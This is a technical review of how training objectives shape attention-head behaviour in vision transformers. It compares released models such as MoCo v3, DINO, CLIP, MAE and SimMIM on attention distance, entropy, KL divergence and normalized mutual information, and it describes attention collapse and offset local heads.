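# How the training objective shapes attention head types in vision and language transformers

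## Attention heads, training objectives and the measures used to compare them

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a set of vectors, called tokens, and uses units called attention heads to pass information between them. A mid-sized model has more than a hundred heads, which develop different behaviours during training. For example, a head in a language model may find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and copy what followed it (an induction head), while a head in an image model may attend only to the patch just left of the current one. Researchers use the term "head type" for a behaviour that recurs in many heads, which they identify by where the heads attend or what they write to the output.

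The types of attention head a model develops depend partly on its training task. For example, a vision model trained to name the object in a photograph and one trained to fill in missing pieces of the photograph have heads that attend in visibly different ways, even when their layers are nearly identical. The task acts on the model through the loss, the number that training reduces. But models with different losses usually also differ in their data, the rules about which tokens may attend to which, whether they have a separate decoder, and small architectural details, so the loss may not explain all of the difference between their heads. Much of the work on this subject is an attempt to separate these effects, which requires being precise about what a head computes and what each loss compares.

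### Tokens, layers and heads

In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, extended the design to images. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A picture 224 pixels wide and high, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, becomes a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patch tokens. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector for that place in the sequence. At the start of training these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from scratch which patches are neighbours. Local attention in such a ViT is therefore a product of training, whereas a convolutional network has locality built in. (Not every later ViT keeps to this. MoCo v3, described below,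 uses two-dimensional sine and cosine embeddings, which encode the layout from the beginning.)

The ViT also has a class token, or CLS token, which corresponds to no patch. It starts as the same learned vector for every picture and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the network. Its final state serves as the summary of the picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the final patch tokens instead works about as well once the learning rate is adjusted.

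Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The heads and the feed-forward network both add their results to the token's running vector. Tokens exchange information only through attention. ViT-Base, the model size used in most comparisons of training methods, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

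The formula for a head comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. The head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. To find out how much token i should draw from token j, it takes the dot product of i's query and j's key and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors (64 in ViT-Base). A softmax then turns all the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to one:

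a(i,j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ a(i,j) vⱼ

In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. If the query and key components are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance d. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming so large that the softmax gradients almost vanish. The weights a(i,1), a(i,2) and so on form the head's attention map for query token i. A ViT-Base head has 197 such maps per image, one for each of the 196 patches and one for the CLS token. Finally, the layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by an output matrix.

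An important modification for text is the causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i. The weight then becomes zero, so no token can attend to a later one. The vision models described here have no such mask.

### What each loss compares

The original ViT was trained on labeled images. A small classifier takes the CLS output and assigns a probability to every class, and the loss is large when the correct class gets a low probability. All of the training signal for an image enters through that one output vector.

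OpenAI's CLIP is trained with captions instead of a fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which reduces its input to one vector. For a batch of N image–caption pairs, the loss raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong pairings. The batch size was 32,768, so each batch had about a billion wrong pairings.

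MoCo v3 does without captions. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, take two random crops of each picture, distort them, and pass them through two encoders, the second of which is a moving average of the first. Write z for the vector of one crop, z⁺ for that of the other crop of the same picture, and z⁻ for the vectors of crops from other pictures in the batch. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is

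−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ]

with τ a constant. It falls when the two crops of one picture get similar vectors and crops of different pictures (the negatives) get dissimilar ones. The vectors come from the CLS output, by way of a small extra network.

DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), also compares crops of one picture but uses no negatives. A student network and a teacher network each turn the CLS output into a probability distribution over a set of abstract categories, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. To keep both networks from producing the same output for every picture, DINO subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs and sharpens them. Other pictures influence the target only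 through that mean. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to match from a small part of the picture what the teacher computes from most of it.

Masked image modeling (MIM) trains a model to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. The idea came from text, but images are far more redundant than sentences, and a single missing patch is often easy to guess from its neighbours. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore hide 75% of the patches, compared with the usual 15% for text. Their method, MAE, passes only the visible patches through the encoder. A smaller decoder then receives the encoded patches, plus placeholder vectors called mask tokens for the missing ones, and predicts pixels. The loss is the mean squared error over only the hidden patches. The decoder is discarded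 after training.

*SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) passes the mask tokens through the encoder along with the visible patches, and a single linear layer predicts the hidden pixels. The loss is the average absolute error on those pixels. *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a separate tokenizer to convert the picture into discrete visual tokens, and the model predicts the tokens for the masked patches. The loss is therefore a classification loss, closer to the one used to predict words.

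These differences matter for studying attention heads. SimMIM and BEiT have no decoder beyond a linear output layer, so the last layers of the main network must do part of the reconstruction. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) attributes the unusual behaviour of BEiT's last layers to this. In MAE, a decoder does the corresponding work, and most measurements leave it out. Researchers also usually measure attention on complete images, which differ from what these encoders receive in training. MAE's encoder sees only about 49 of 196 patches, while SimMIM's sees mask tokens that complete images do not contain. When He and colleagues put mask tokens into MAE's encoder, the accuracy of a linear classifier on its frozen features fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They suspect the cause is that the encoder was trained with mask tokens but tested without them.

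In causal language modeling, a text model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the loss covers every position in the text. The causal mask, which blocks attention to later tokens, is necessary because the model would otherwise copy the answer. The mask can also be used with other losses. CLIP's text encoder, for example, has a causal mask but a contrastive loss. Its designers kept the mask so that they could start from a pretrained language model or add a language-modeling loss.

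Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a text model with attention in both directions, on masked language modeling. The model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and the loss covers only the hidden tokens. A masked diffusion language model also has attention in both directions and trains on the same task, but at many masking rates, from a few tokens hidden to nearly all of them. Training across these rates lets it generate text by starting with a fully masked sequence and filling it in over several steps.

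### Families of methods, and where the loss sits

The usual names for families of vision methods are inconsistent. Walmer and colleagues compare six models and group CLIP with label supervision under "explicit supervision", since captions, like labels, come from outside the image. Yet CLIP's loss has the same InfoNCE form as that of MoCo v3, which they class as contrastive. They also class DINO as contrastive, although Caron and colleagues state that their framework has neither "a queue nor a contrastive loss".

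*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is inconsistent about how to classify DINO. Its appendix notes that such methods use no negatives and sets self-distillation aside, but a plot in the same appendix lists DINO among the contrastive methods. The classification of MoCo v3 is also unsettled, even though it uses negatives and a standard contrastive loss. *A Study on Self-Supervised Pretraining for Vision Problems in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2024) points out that MoCo v3 can equally well be described as self-distillation with a contrastive loss, because its second encoder has the same role as DINO's teacher.

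A more useful distinction here is between losses on whole pictures and losses on patches. An image-level objective computes its loss on one summary vector per picture. Label supervision, CLIP, MoCo v3 and DINO are all image-level, regardless of family. A patch-level objective computes a separate loss for each hidden patch, as MAE, SimMIM and BEiT do. Park and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms image-level and token-level. The survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021) also describes DINO as image-level and contrasts it with EsViT, a later method that combines both kinds of loss by keeping DINO's loss and adding a term for matching patches across two versions of a picture.

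The distinction between image-level and patch-level losses plausibly matters for attention. Under an image-level loss, a patch affects the outcome only through what the summary vector collects from it, so the model isn't directly rewarded for keeping patches distinct. A patch-level loss requires a separate prediction for each hidden position, and an attention map that does not depend on the query's position helps little with this. The argument is informal, and it is weakest for MAE, whose encoder never processes hidden positions.

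Causal, masked and masked diffusion language models all compute a loss per token, so that property can't explain differences between their attention heads. The mask is the obvious candidate explanation.

The released vision models also differ in their training data and image augmentations, so comparing them means comparing whole training recipes, not just where the loss is applied. CLIP was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, while MoCo v3 and DINO were trained on the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet images without their labels. The label-supervised model in *Teaching Matters* was first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. MoCo v3 and DINO distort colours and blur their crops, whereas CLIP and MAE only crop.

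### Four measures of attention

The oldest of the measures is attention distance, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced as a counterpart to the receptive field of a convolutional network. For each query patch, it sums the distances to all other patches, each weighted by the attention that patch receives, and then averages these sums over queries and images. A low value means that the head attends mostly to nearby patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report the distance in pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, while Walmer and colleagues scale the image to a square with sides of length one, so their figures need conversion before they can be compared. For reference, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a square image has an attention distance of a little over half the image's width. The CLS token has no position, so attention to it has no distance.

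*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) uses two more measures. The entropy of an attention map, −Σⱼ a(i,j) ln a(i,j), separates focused from broad attention. It is zero when all the weight falls on one token and reaches its maximum, ln N, when N tokens share the weight equally. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σⱼ a(i,j) ln [a(i,j)/b(i,j)], compares the attention maps of two heads, a and b, for the same query. It is zero when the maps are identical and grows as they differ. Its average over the pairs of heads in a layer measures head diversity.

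Normalized mutual information (NMI) is the measure Park and colleagues chose for a different property, namely how much a head's attention map depends on the query. Suppose someone picks a query patch q at random, each with probability 1/N, and then picks a key patch k with the probabilities in that query's attention map. If the map is the same for every query, knowing q says nothing about k. The score is

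NMI = I(q,k) / √( H(q) H(k) )

where I is the mutual information of q and k, and H(q) and H(k) are their entropies. The mutual information equals H(k) minus the average entropy of the individual maps, so NMI is high when each map is narrow but the maps together cover the picture. Zero means one map for all queries. When that holds for nearly all the queries and heads of a layer, Park and colleagues speak of attention collapse into homogeneity.

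A toy case makes the relations clearer. Put four patches in a row, one unit apart, and consider four heads.

| Head | Attention distance | Entropy | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all four patches | 1.25 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0 |
| Half on patch 3 and half on patch 4, for every query | 1.25 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 |
| All weight on the query patch itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All weight on the mirror-image patch (1 with 4, 2 with 3) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

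The distance of 1.25 in the second row is an average over queries. Patch 1 is 2.5 units from its targets on average, patch 2 is 1.5 units away, and patches 3 and 4 are each half a unit away. The uniform head has the same distance by a coincidence of the layout, so only entropy distinguishes the two heads.

The mirror head has the longest attention distance of the four heads, but its NMI is 1, which means it has not collapsed. A rise in attention distance is therefore not evidence of collapse. NMI can also take intermediate values. For example, if patches 1 and 2 each split their attention equally across that pair, and patches 3 and 4 do the same within theirs, the NMI and the attention distance are both 0.5.

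KL divergence measures how much two heads differ from each other, which the table cannot show. Two copies of the mirror head have a divergence of zero, although each depends entirely on the query. The uniform head and the head fixed on the last two patches both ignore the query, but KL(fixed ‖ uniform) is ln 2 and KL(uniform ‖ fixed) is infinite, because the uniform head puts weight where the fixed head has none. (A softmax never gives an exact zero, so real divergences are finite, though they can be very large.) Collapse across queries and sameness across heads therefore need separate checks. Distance, entropy and NMI also do not capture direction, so a head that always attends to the left neighbour gets the same scores as one that always attends to the right.

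Attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention from many heads although they carry little content, also complicate the comparison. On a grid of 196 patches, a head that gives 90% of its weight to one fixed patch and the remaining 10% to the query patch itself has an NMI of about 0.25. Without the sink, its NMI would be 1, although the part of its behaviour that depends on the query is the same in both cases.

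All of these measures use only the attention map, and how much a map reveals is open to dispute. An attention weight measures how much one token counts in the weighted sum for another, which is why Xie and colleagues, in the 2022 comparison, call attention "naturally interpretable". But the head multiplies every weight by a value vector, and value vectors differ in length, so a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. The output matrix then determines what the result adds to the token, so two heads with identical maps can have quite different effects. In later layers, a patch token also no longer represents only its own patch. A head that attends to the patch with a dog's ear may be using information that earlier layers moved there from the background. To account for this mixing in their pictures of attention, Dosovitskiy and colleagues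 used attention rollout, which averages the weights over heads and multiplies the resulting matrices through all the layers, but still leaves out the value vectors.

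## How far and how differently heads attend in released vision models

Most of the evidence on how training tasks shape attention heads in vision comes from running a few thousand photographs through released models and comparing the attention maps. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 did this for the models described above, and their findings agree for the last layers. In models trained with an image-level loss, the heads in these layers all attend broadly and, where this has been checked, almost identically. Models trained to reconstruct patches keep a mixture of local and global heads. The findings differ for the first layers, where the amount of data and the augmentation also have large effects.

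### Three comparisons of released models

All three studies mainly use ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, so the models they compare each have 144 heads and a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Xie and colleagues compare SimMIM with MoCo v3 and with DeiT, a ViT trained on ImageNet labels with heavy augmentation. They compute attention distance, entropy and the KL divergence between heads. They plot a point for every head, so readers can distinguish a layer with half its heads local and half global from one whose heads are all somewhere in between. They also compare label supervision with SimMIM on SwinV2, a transformer whose heads attend only within windows of the image, and get similar results.

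Park and colleagues compare MoCo v3 with SimMIM on attention distance and NMI, using ImageNet validation images. To check whether the results are specific to these two models, they repeat both measurements on DINO, BEiT, MAE and a version of MoCo v3 without the moving average, which stands in for the older contrastive method SimCLR. MoCo v3, its variant and DINO have longer attention distances and lower NMI than SimMIM, BEiT and MAE.

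Walmer and colleagues cover more models but use only one of the four measures, attention distance. They compare a label-supervised ViT, CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT on 5,000 images, 100 from each of 50 ImageNet classes. An appendix extends the measurement to 20 released models, from ViT-Small to ViT-Huge, with patches of 8 to 32 pixels. In these models too, the order of local and global layers depends mainly on the training method and hardly on model or patch size.

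All three groups publish these results mainly as curves and scatter plots, so readers can compare shapes and rankings between the studies but can rarely compare numbers.

### Disagreement about the first layers

The earliest measurements suggested a simple progression from local to global attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of a label-supervised ViT attend to most of the image while others stay close to the query patch, and that attention distance increases with depth. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) examined ViTs trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million labeled images. It found the same mixture in the two lowest layers and only global heads in the two highest. Xie and colleagues report much the same pattern in DeiT and MoCo v3.

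In all six models that Walmer and colleagues studied, the average attention distance starts high, drops around layers 3 to 6, and only then develops differently depending on the training method. They present this as a contradiction of Raghu and colleagues, but part of the disagreement may come from the choice of layers, because Raghu and colleagues plotted only the two lowest and two highest, which can't show a dip between them. The conflict with Dosovitskiy and colleagues and with Xie and colleagues remains, since both groups describe the distance rising from the lowest layers.

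Park and colleagues' results on MoCo v3 fit the dip. Most layers of that model attend globally and depend little on the query, but the third layer is local and strongly query-dependent. In one or two early layers, the model's average NMI matches or exceeds SimMIM's. NMI also varies unusually widely between heads in those layers, because a few heads have values close to 1 while the rest resemble heads in other layers. A small number of heads may therefore account for the local stage, and layer averages don't show this.

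The early layers are weak evidence about the effect of the loss because other parts of the training change them so much. Raghu and colleagues found no local heads in the early layers of large ViTs trained only on the much smaller ImageNet, although the task was still classification. Those models were also much less accurate.

Augmentation can have an equally large effect. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained a small ViT, with 8 layers of 8 heads, on the 50,000 tiny training images of CIFAR-100. They added or removed one component of the training recipe at a time, keeping the architecture and optimizer fixed. The decisive component was CutMix, which cuts a rectangle out of one picture and pastes it into another. They measured attention distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. On this scale, evenly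 spread attention would score about 0.42. The minimum distance was 0.024 or less in every run with CutMix and stayed above 0.21 without it. They suggest that having to classify from part of a picture favours local attention.

DeiT's training recipe includes CutMix, while the label-supervised ViT-Base of Walmer and colleagues used RandAugment and Mixup, which blends whole images. The two supervised models in these studies therefore differ in their use of CutMix, the component that mattered most in the small experiment. It is unknown whether CutMix has such an effect in a 144-head model trained on ImageNet.

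### Attention collapse in the last layers

In the second half of the network, attention distances differ clearly by training method. Walmer and colleagues found only global heads in the last layers of the label-supervised ViT, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3, but a wide range of distances in MAE and BEiT. Xie and colleagues found the same contrast between SimMIM and two other models, DeiT and MoCo v3. They also measured the entropy of each head's attention. In DeiT and MoCo v3, some heads in the lower layers focus on very few tokens, whereas most heads in the higher layers spread their attention widely. SimMIM has both focused and broad heads in every layer.

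In DeiT and MoCo v3, the broad heads mostly attend to the same things. The KL divergence between heads shrinks with depth and almost disappears in the last three layers. In SimMIM, it remains large in all layers.

Park and colleagues compared the attention maps of two query patches in different parts of a picture. In the later layers of MoCo v3, the two maps are almost identical, and both trace the shape of the main object. The same happens across heads and for other queries, so NMI is low. This pattern is called attention collapse into homogeneity. SimMIM's two maps differ, each covering the patch's own surroundings and patches that look similar. Together, the two studies show that MoCo v3 has lost variety across both queries and heads by its last layers.

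DINO reaches this state gradually across its layers. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *UNIP*, a study of pretrained models for segmenting infrared images, show three layers of a DINO ViT-Small. In layer 5, each patch attends to its neighbours. By layer 9, it also attends to the foreground object, and in layer 12 every patch attends to the foreground with nearly the same map. The model's NMI falls with depth and approaches zero. They report the same progression in label-supervised models of several sizes.

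The formula for a head shows what collapse does to the tokens. If every query has the same map, the weight a(i,j) no longer depends on i and can be written a(j). The head's output for token i is then

outputᵢ = Σⱼ a(j) vⱼ

which is the same vector for every i. The head adds one constant to all the tokens of the picture, so it cannot make them more different from each other. Park and colleagues observed nearly this when they plotted the 196 patch tokens of a picture before and after the last attention layer of MoCo v3. The whole cloud of tokens moved in one direction and kept its shape.

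The constant differs between pictures, however, and the attention layers push the clouds of different pictures apart. This helps a linear classifier separate them and suits a loss that compares whole pictures. Attention collapse is therefore different from the failure that DINO's centring and sharpening prevent, in which the network produces the same output for every picture. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a solution with collapsed attention from the contrastive loss.

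### Whether more heads help

If the heads in a layer do the same thing, adding more should help little. Park and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine similarity of the heads' outputs, which depend on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. In the late layers, MoCo v3 has more similar outputs across heads than SimMIM, more similar tokens across image positions, and more similar tokens before and after an attention layer. Going from ViT-Small to ViT-Base made SimMIM's heads more diverse but hardly changed those of MoCo v3. Going from ViT-Base to ViT-Large, which doubles the number of layers to 24, mostly added redundant layers to MoCo v3.

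This comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of heads. ViT-Base has twice as many heads per layer as a standard ViT-Small, but its token vectors are also twice as long. Park and colleagues trained their small and large models for only 100 epochs, and the large one with a quarter of the batch size. Walmer and colleagues note that the ViT-Small released with MoCo v3 has 12 heads per layer instead of the usual 6, the same number as ViT-Base. The comparison is evidence about adding heads only if the ViT-Small that Park and colleagues trained had 6.

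Xie and colleagues removed layers from the end of a label-supervised SwinV2 and fine-tuned the rest. With two to eight layers removed, the model was better than the full one at estimating human poses and about as good at estimating depth. SimMIM models did not benefit from losing layers. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the lack of diversity among the supervised model's last heads. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that the last layers of a classifier discard spatial detail these two tasks need.

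### Labels and contrastive losses give similar heads

Xie and colleagues had expected masked image modeling to differ from label supervision. They were surprised that MoCo v3, which like SimMIM is trained without labels, behaves so much like DeiT on attention distance, entropy and head diversity. The obvious thing MoCo v3 and DeiT share is an image-level loss. Walmer and colleagues' results extend the grouping to CLIP and DINO, although only for attention distance. Together, the two studies suggest that the important division is between image-level and patch-level losses rather than between supervised and self-supervised models.

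Xie and colleagues explain the similarity differently. A linear classifier on MoCo v3's frozen features reaches 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, so its last-layer features must already be close to those of a supervised model. The two explanations are compatible, since an image-level loss may make the features easy to classify.

The likeness also has limits. Xie and colleagues compared the features of different layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score with a maximum of 1. SimMIM's layers are all very similar to each other, scoring about 0.9 to 1, while DeiT's scores range from about 0.5 to 1. MoCo v3 resembles SimMIM on this measure. The image-level models also differ in where they attend, which attention distance does not measure. In the later layers, the CLS tokens of DINO and MoCo v3 attend mostly to the main object, whereas those of CLIP and the label-supervised ViT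 attend to a few scattered patches that seem to have no spatial meaning.

### Masked models and the position of the decoder

SimMIM most clearly keeps both local and global heads at every depth. Its average attention distance is close to that of DeiT's lower layers and declines slightly towards the last layers. Other masked models are less uniform. Zhang and colleagues found mostly local attention throughout a small MAE, with some attention to the foreground in the deep layers. In MAE's ViT-Large, attention is local in the early and late layers, while patches in the middle layers attend to their neighbours and the foreground.

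Some of this variety depends on where reconstruction takes place. SimMIM and BEiT reconstruct in their last layers, while MAE does so largely in a separate decoder. Park and colleagues measured MAE's encoder and decoder on unmasked images. NMI is lower in the late encoder layers than in the corresponding layers of SimMIM, and higher in the decoder. They conclude that the decoder reconstructs patches from their neighbours.

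Much of the query dependence in SimMIM's last layers may therefore come from decoding. Park and colleagues mainly compare MoCo v3 with SimMIM, so their contrast includes this effect and is larger than it would be between MoCo v3 and MAE. But even without its decoder, MAE's encoder still has higher NMI than the contrastive models and DINO, so decoding does not account for all of the contrast.

Even with a separate decoder, an encoder can still do some of the decoding. Using CKA, Walmer and colleagues found that the last layers of BEiT resemble its first layers more than its middle ones, as one would expect if they were restoring local detail. MAE's ViT-Base lacks this pattern, but its ViT-Large and ViT-Huge have it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in NMI, which first falls with depth in MAE's ViT-Large and then rises again. The extra layers at the end of a large MAE encoder seem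 to do some of the decoder's work. However, late local attention is not limited to large models. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) reports low attention distance and entropy in the higher layers of a small MAE model.

KAMIM, a masked model closely related to SimMIM, appears to be an exception. *Keypoint Aware Masked Image Modelling* (2024), which introduces it, reports an NMI near zero at all depths and describes this as a collapse like that of contrastive learning. However, the attention distances all lie between 99.57 and 99.97 pixels. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 16-pixel patches has a distance of 99.75 pixels on an image 192 pixels wide, the size on which SimMIM trains. If the KAMIM measurements used that size, the model's heads were attending almost evenly to all patches, which is closer to an untrained network than to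 MoCo v3's focus on objects.

### Newer models and missing measurements

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2026), which reports the mutual information between query and key positions in each layer. This is NMI without the normalization. It drops markedly towards the deeper layers in DINO, MoCo v3 and a related method called Mugs, while in MAE it rises around the middle of the network and stays high to the end. These results agree with the earlier studies about late layers, and with the dip that Walmer and colleagues found after a more global start.

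Their measurements also include DINOv2 and DINOv3, successors of DINO that add a masked-patch loss to the image-level one and train on far more images (142 million and about 1.7 billion). The DINOv2 version they measured has registers, extra tokens that absorb attention that would otherwise concentrate on a few patches. DINOv2 has the highest and most persistent mutual information of all the models measured. DINOv3's is lower but similarly persistent, and neither model shows the late drop of the original DINO.

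The high value for DINOv2 may be partly due to its registers. The calculation includes only patch-to-patch attention, rescaled to sum to one, so it leaves out attention that goes to a register regardless of the query. In a model without registers, that attention might go to a patch instead and lower the score.

Yu and colleagues call the mutual information a measure of locality, although strictly it measures how much attention depends on the query. They have separate evidence that position plays a part. They sorted the key vectors of patches from many pictures into 27 clusters. In MAE, patches from the bottom-left corner consistently fall into one cluster whatever the picture shows, whereas DINO's clusters depend much more on content. Across models and layers, the strength of this positional effect in keys and queries correlates with the mutual information at 0.70. Queries and keys that encode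 position can directly produce attention maps that follow the query's position.

CLIP is the main gap in coverage among the older models. Neither Park and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues included it. Yu and colleagues use a CLIP model in their clustering experiments but report no mutual information for it. There appears to be no published layer-by-layer measurement of NMI or of KL divergence between heads for CLIP or for the newer SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which also learn from captions. The table shows which studies cover which models.

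| Model | Level of the loss | Attention distance | KL divergence between heads | NMI or mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-supervised ViTs | Image | Xie, Walmer, Raghu | Xie | Attention maps described by Zhang |
| CLIP | Image | Walmer | None found | None found |
| MoCo v3 | Image | Park, Xie, Walmer | Xie | Park, Yu |
| DINO | Image | Park, Walmer | None found | Park, Zhang, Yu |
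| SimMIM | Patch | Park, Xie | Xie | Park |
| BEiT | Patch | Park, Walmer | None found | Park |
| MAE | Patch | Park, Walmer | None found | Park, Zhang, Yu |
| DINOv2 with registers, DINOv3 | Both | None found | None found | Yu |

Indirect evidence suggests that CLIP's late layers have also collapsed. Walmer and colleagues found that CLIP's scattered patches of high attention recur across heads and layers, for patch queries as well as for the CLS token. Maps like these would give low NMI and little difference between heads. Two papers from November 2026 suggest that artifacts and attention sinks may complicate this reading. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) finds that artifacts badly distort the attention maps of CLIP and DeiT III, a successor of DeiT, but affect only a single patch in DINOv2. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) examines one selected head in each of several models.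 In SigLIP, that head sends about a third of every patch's attention to the same patch. A sink of that size would lower NMI without bringing it near zero. On a grid of 196 patches, a head that gave the remaining two thirds to the query patch itself would still score about 0.75. Only a measurement that treats sinks separately could show how much of CLIP's apparent sameness comes from them.

### What released models cannot separate

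The released models differ in training length as well as in data and augmentation. DeiT's ViT-Base was trained for 300 passes through ImageNet and MAE's for 1,600. Of the six ViTs that Walmer and colleagues study, only the label-supervised one had a final round of fine-tuning on labels from ImageNet, the dataset that also supplies the test pictures.

MoCo v3 and MAE were both trained on ImageNet without labels, and both use fixed sine and cosine position embeddings, yet their late layers are at opposite ends of the NMI scale. The training images and position embeddings therefore can't explain this gap, but augmentation could, since it differs between the two.

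DINO and iBOT are more closely matched. iBOT keeps DINO's image-level loss and also predicts features for masked patches. Both were trained on ImageNet, and the ViT-Small versions that Zhang and colleagues compare had equally long training runs. iBOT resembles DINO in the early and middle layers but has higher NMI in the deep layers, where a patch-level loss should make the difference.

Fine-tuning offers another comparison because it starts from a model's existing weights. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned SimMIM on ImageNet labels, the NMI of its later layers fell significantly. Their recipe includes Mixup and CutMix, so the labels may not be the only cause. Xie and colleagues saw a similar change in a SwinV2 model pretrained with SimMIM. After fine-tuning, it behaved much like a model trained on labels from the start, except that the heads in its last two layers remained more diverse.

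## Spatial types of head found in released vision models

Attention distance and NMI do not measure the direction in which a head attends. Walmer and colleagues showed this direction by plotting each head's average attention, first for their six ViT-Base models and then for all 20 models in their collection. In the early layers, every model has similar kinds of local head, whatever its training task. The later layers differ by task, but part of this difference probably comes from a few unusual patch tokens that distort the attention of nearly all heads.

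### Local heads in an aligned average

An ordinary average over many attention maps hides local heads, because the region they attend to moves with the query. Walmer and colleagues therefore shift each map to put the query patch at the centre before averaging. They do this for every patch query in 5,000 ImageNet images and call the result an aligned aggregated attention map. On a 14 by 14 grid, a key patch can be up to 13 patches away from the query in each direction, so the possible displacements form a 27 by 27 grid. A head that always attends to the patch above the query produces one bright spot just above the centre.

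The maps show four types of local head:

- A strict local head attends almost entirely to the query patch itself.
- A soft local head attends to a wider neighbourhood around the query.
- An axial local head attends to a neighbourhood stretched along the row, the column or both.
- An offset local head attends to a point or small region at a fixed displacement from the query, such as the patch to its left.

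Attention distance barely separates some of these head types. Away from the edges of the image, a soft head that spreads its attention evenly over the 3 by 3 block around the query has an attention distance of 1.07 patches, while a head that attends only to the left neighbour has a distance of exactly 1. NMI does separate these two heads (about 0.6 for the first and nearly 1 for the second), but only the aligned map shows the direction in which the second head attends.

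The aligned average captures only behaviour tied to position. A head that attends to the left in half the pictures and to the right in the other half has the same average as one that always attends to both sides, and the average for a head that follows objects is spread over a wide area. Walmer and colleagues also identify the types by eye and give examples rather than counts, so their study can't show whether one training method produces more heads of a given type than another.

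All 20 models have offset heads. Each model has many, with different offsets, and some of the larger models also have diagonal offsets. The training task seems to affect how deep these heads occur. In the label-supervised ViTs, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3, they typically occur only in the first three to six layers, while MAE and BEiT also have them in deeper layers. This fits the local attention that masked models keep in their later layers. It also makes sense for the task, since filling in a patch requires information about which side each neighbour is on.

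### Whether offset heads are necessary

Walmer and colleagues believe a ViT needs offset heads because it has no other easy way to check how two features are arranged. A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each displacement, so it can respond to a wheel below a car door but not to one above it. A soft local head can detect a wheel near the door, but its attention is symmetrical, so it gives the same result for both arrangements. A head that always attends to the patch below can distinguish them.

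All 20 models have offset heads, but this does not prove that they need them to work out how features are arranged. Walmer and colleagues did not remove the heads or train a model that could not form them. At least one other solution is also possible. Patch tokens carry information about their own position, so a symmetrical head can pass on both a feature and its location, and later feed-forward layers could in principle work out the arrangement. Offset heads may just be the easiest solution to learn.

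The type of position embedding does not explain offset heads either. In the fixed sine and cosine embeddings of MoCo v3 and MAE, a step of one patch corresponds to the same linear transformation everywhere on the grid, which a head's query and key matrices can learn directly. The label-supervised ViT starts with embeddings that contain no layout information, yet it also develops offset heads. All 20 models share the basic architecture and training on ordinary images, so these are better candidates than the loss for explaining why offset heads exist.

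### Object heads and sparse repeating patterns

The CLS token has no position, so Walmer and colleagues averaged its attention maps over the same 5,000 images without aligning them. From the middle layers on, the averages for DINO and MoCo v3 tend to be blobs in the centre of the image, because their heads follow the main object and photographers usually put it there. The averages for MAE and BEiT are more varied, probably because these models have to reconstruct every part of the image.

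MAE differs less from DINO and MoCo v3 on single images. Walmer and colleagues show the attention of the first head in the last layer for ten images, and in all three models this head tends to attend to the main object. In BEiT it does not, which may again be because its last layers do decoding.

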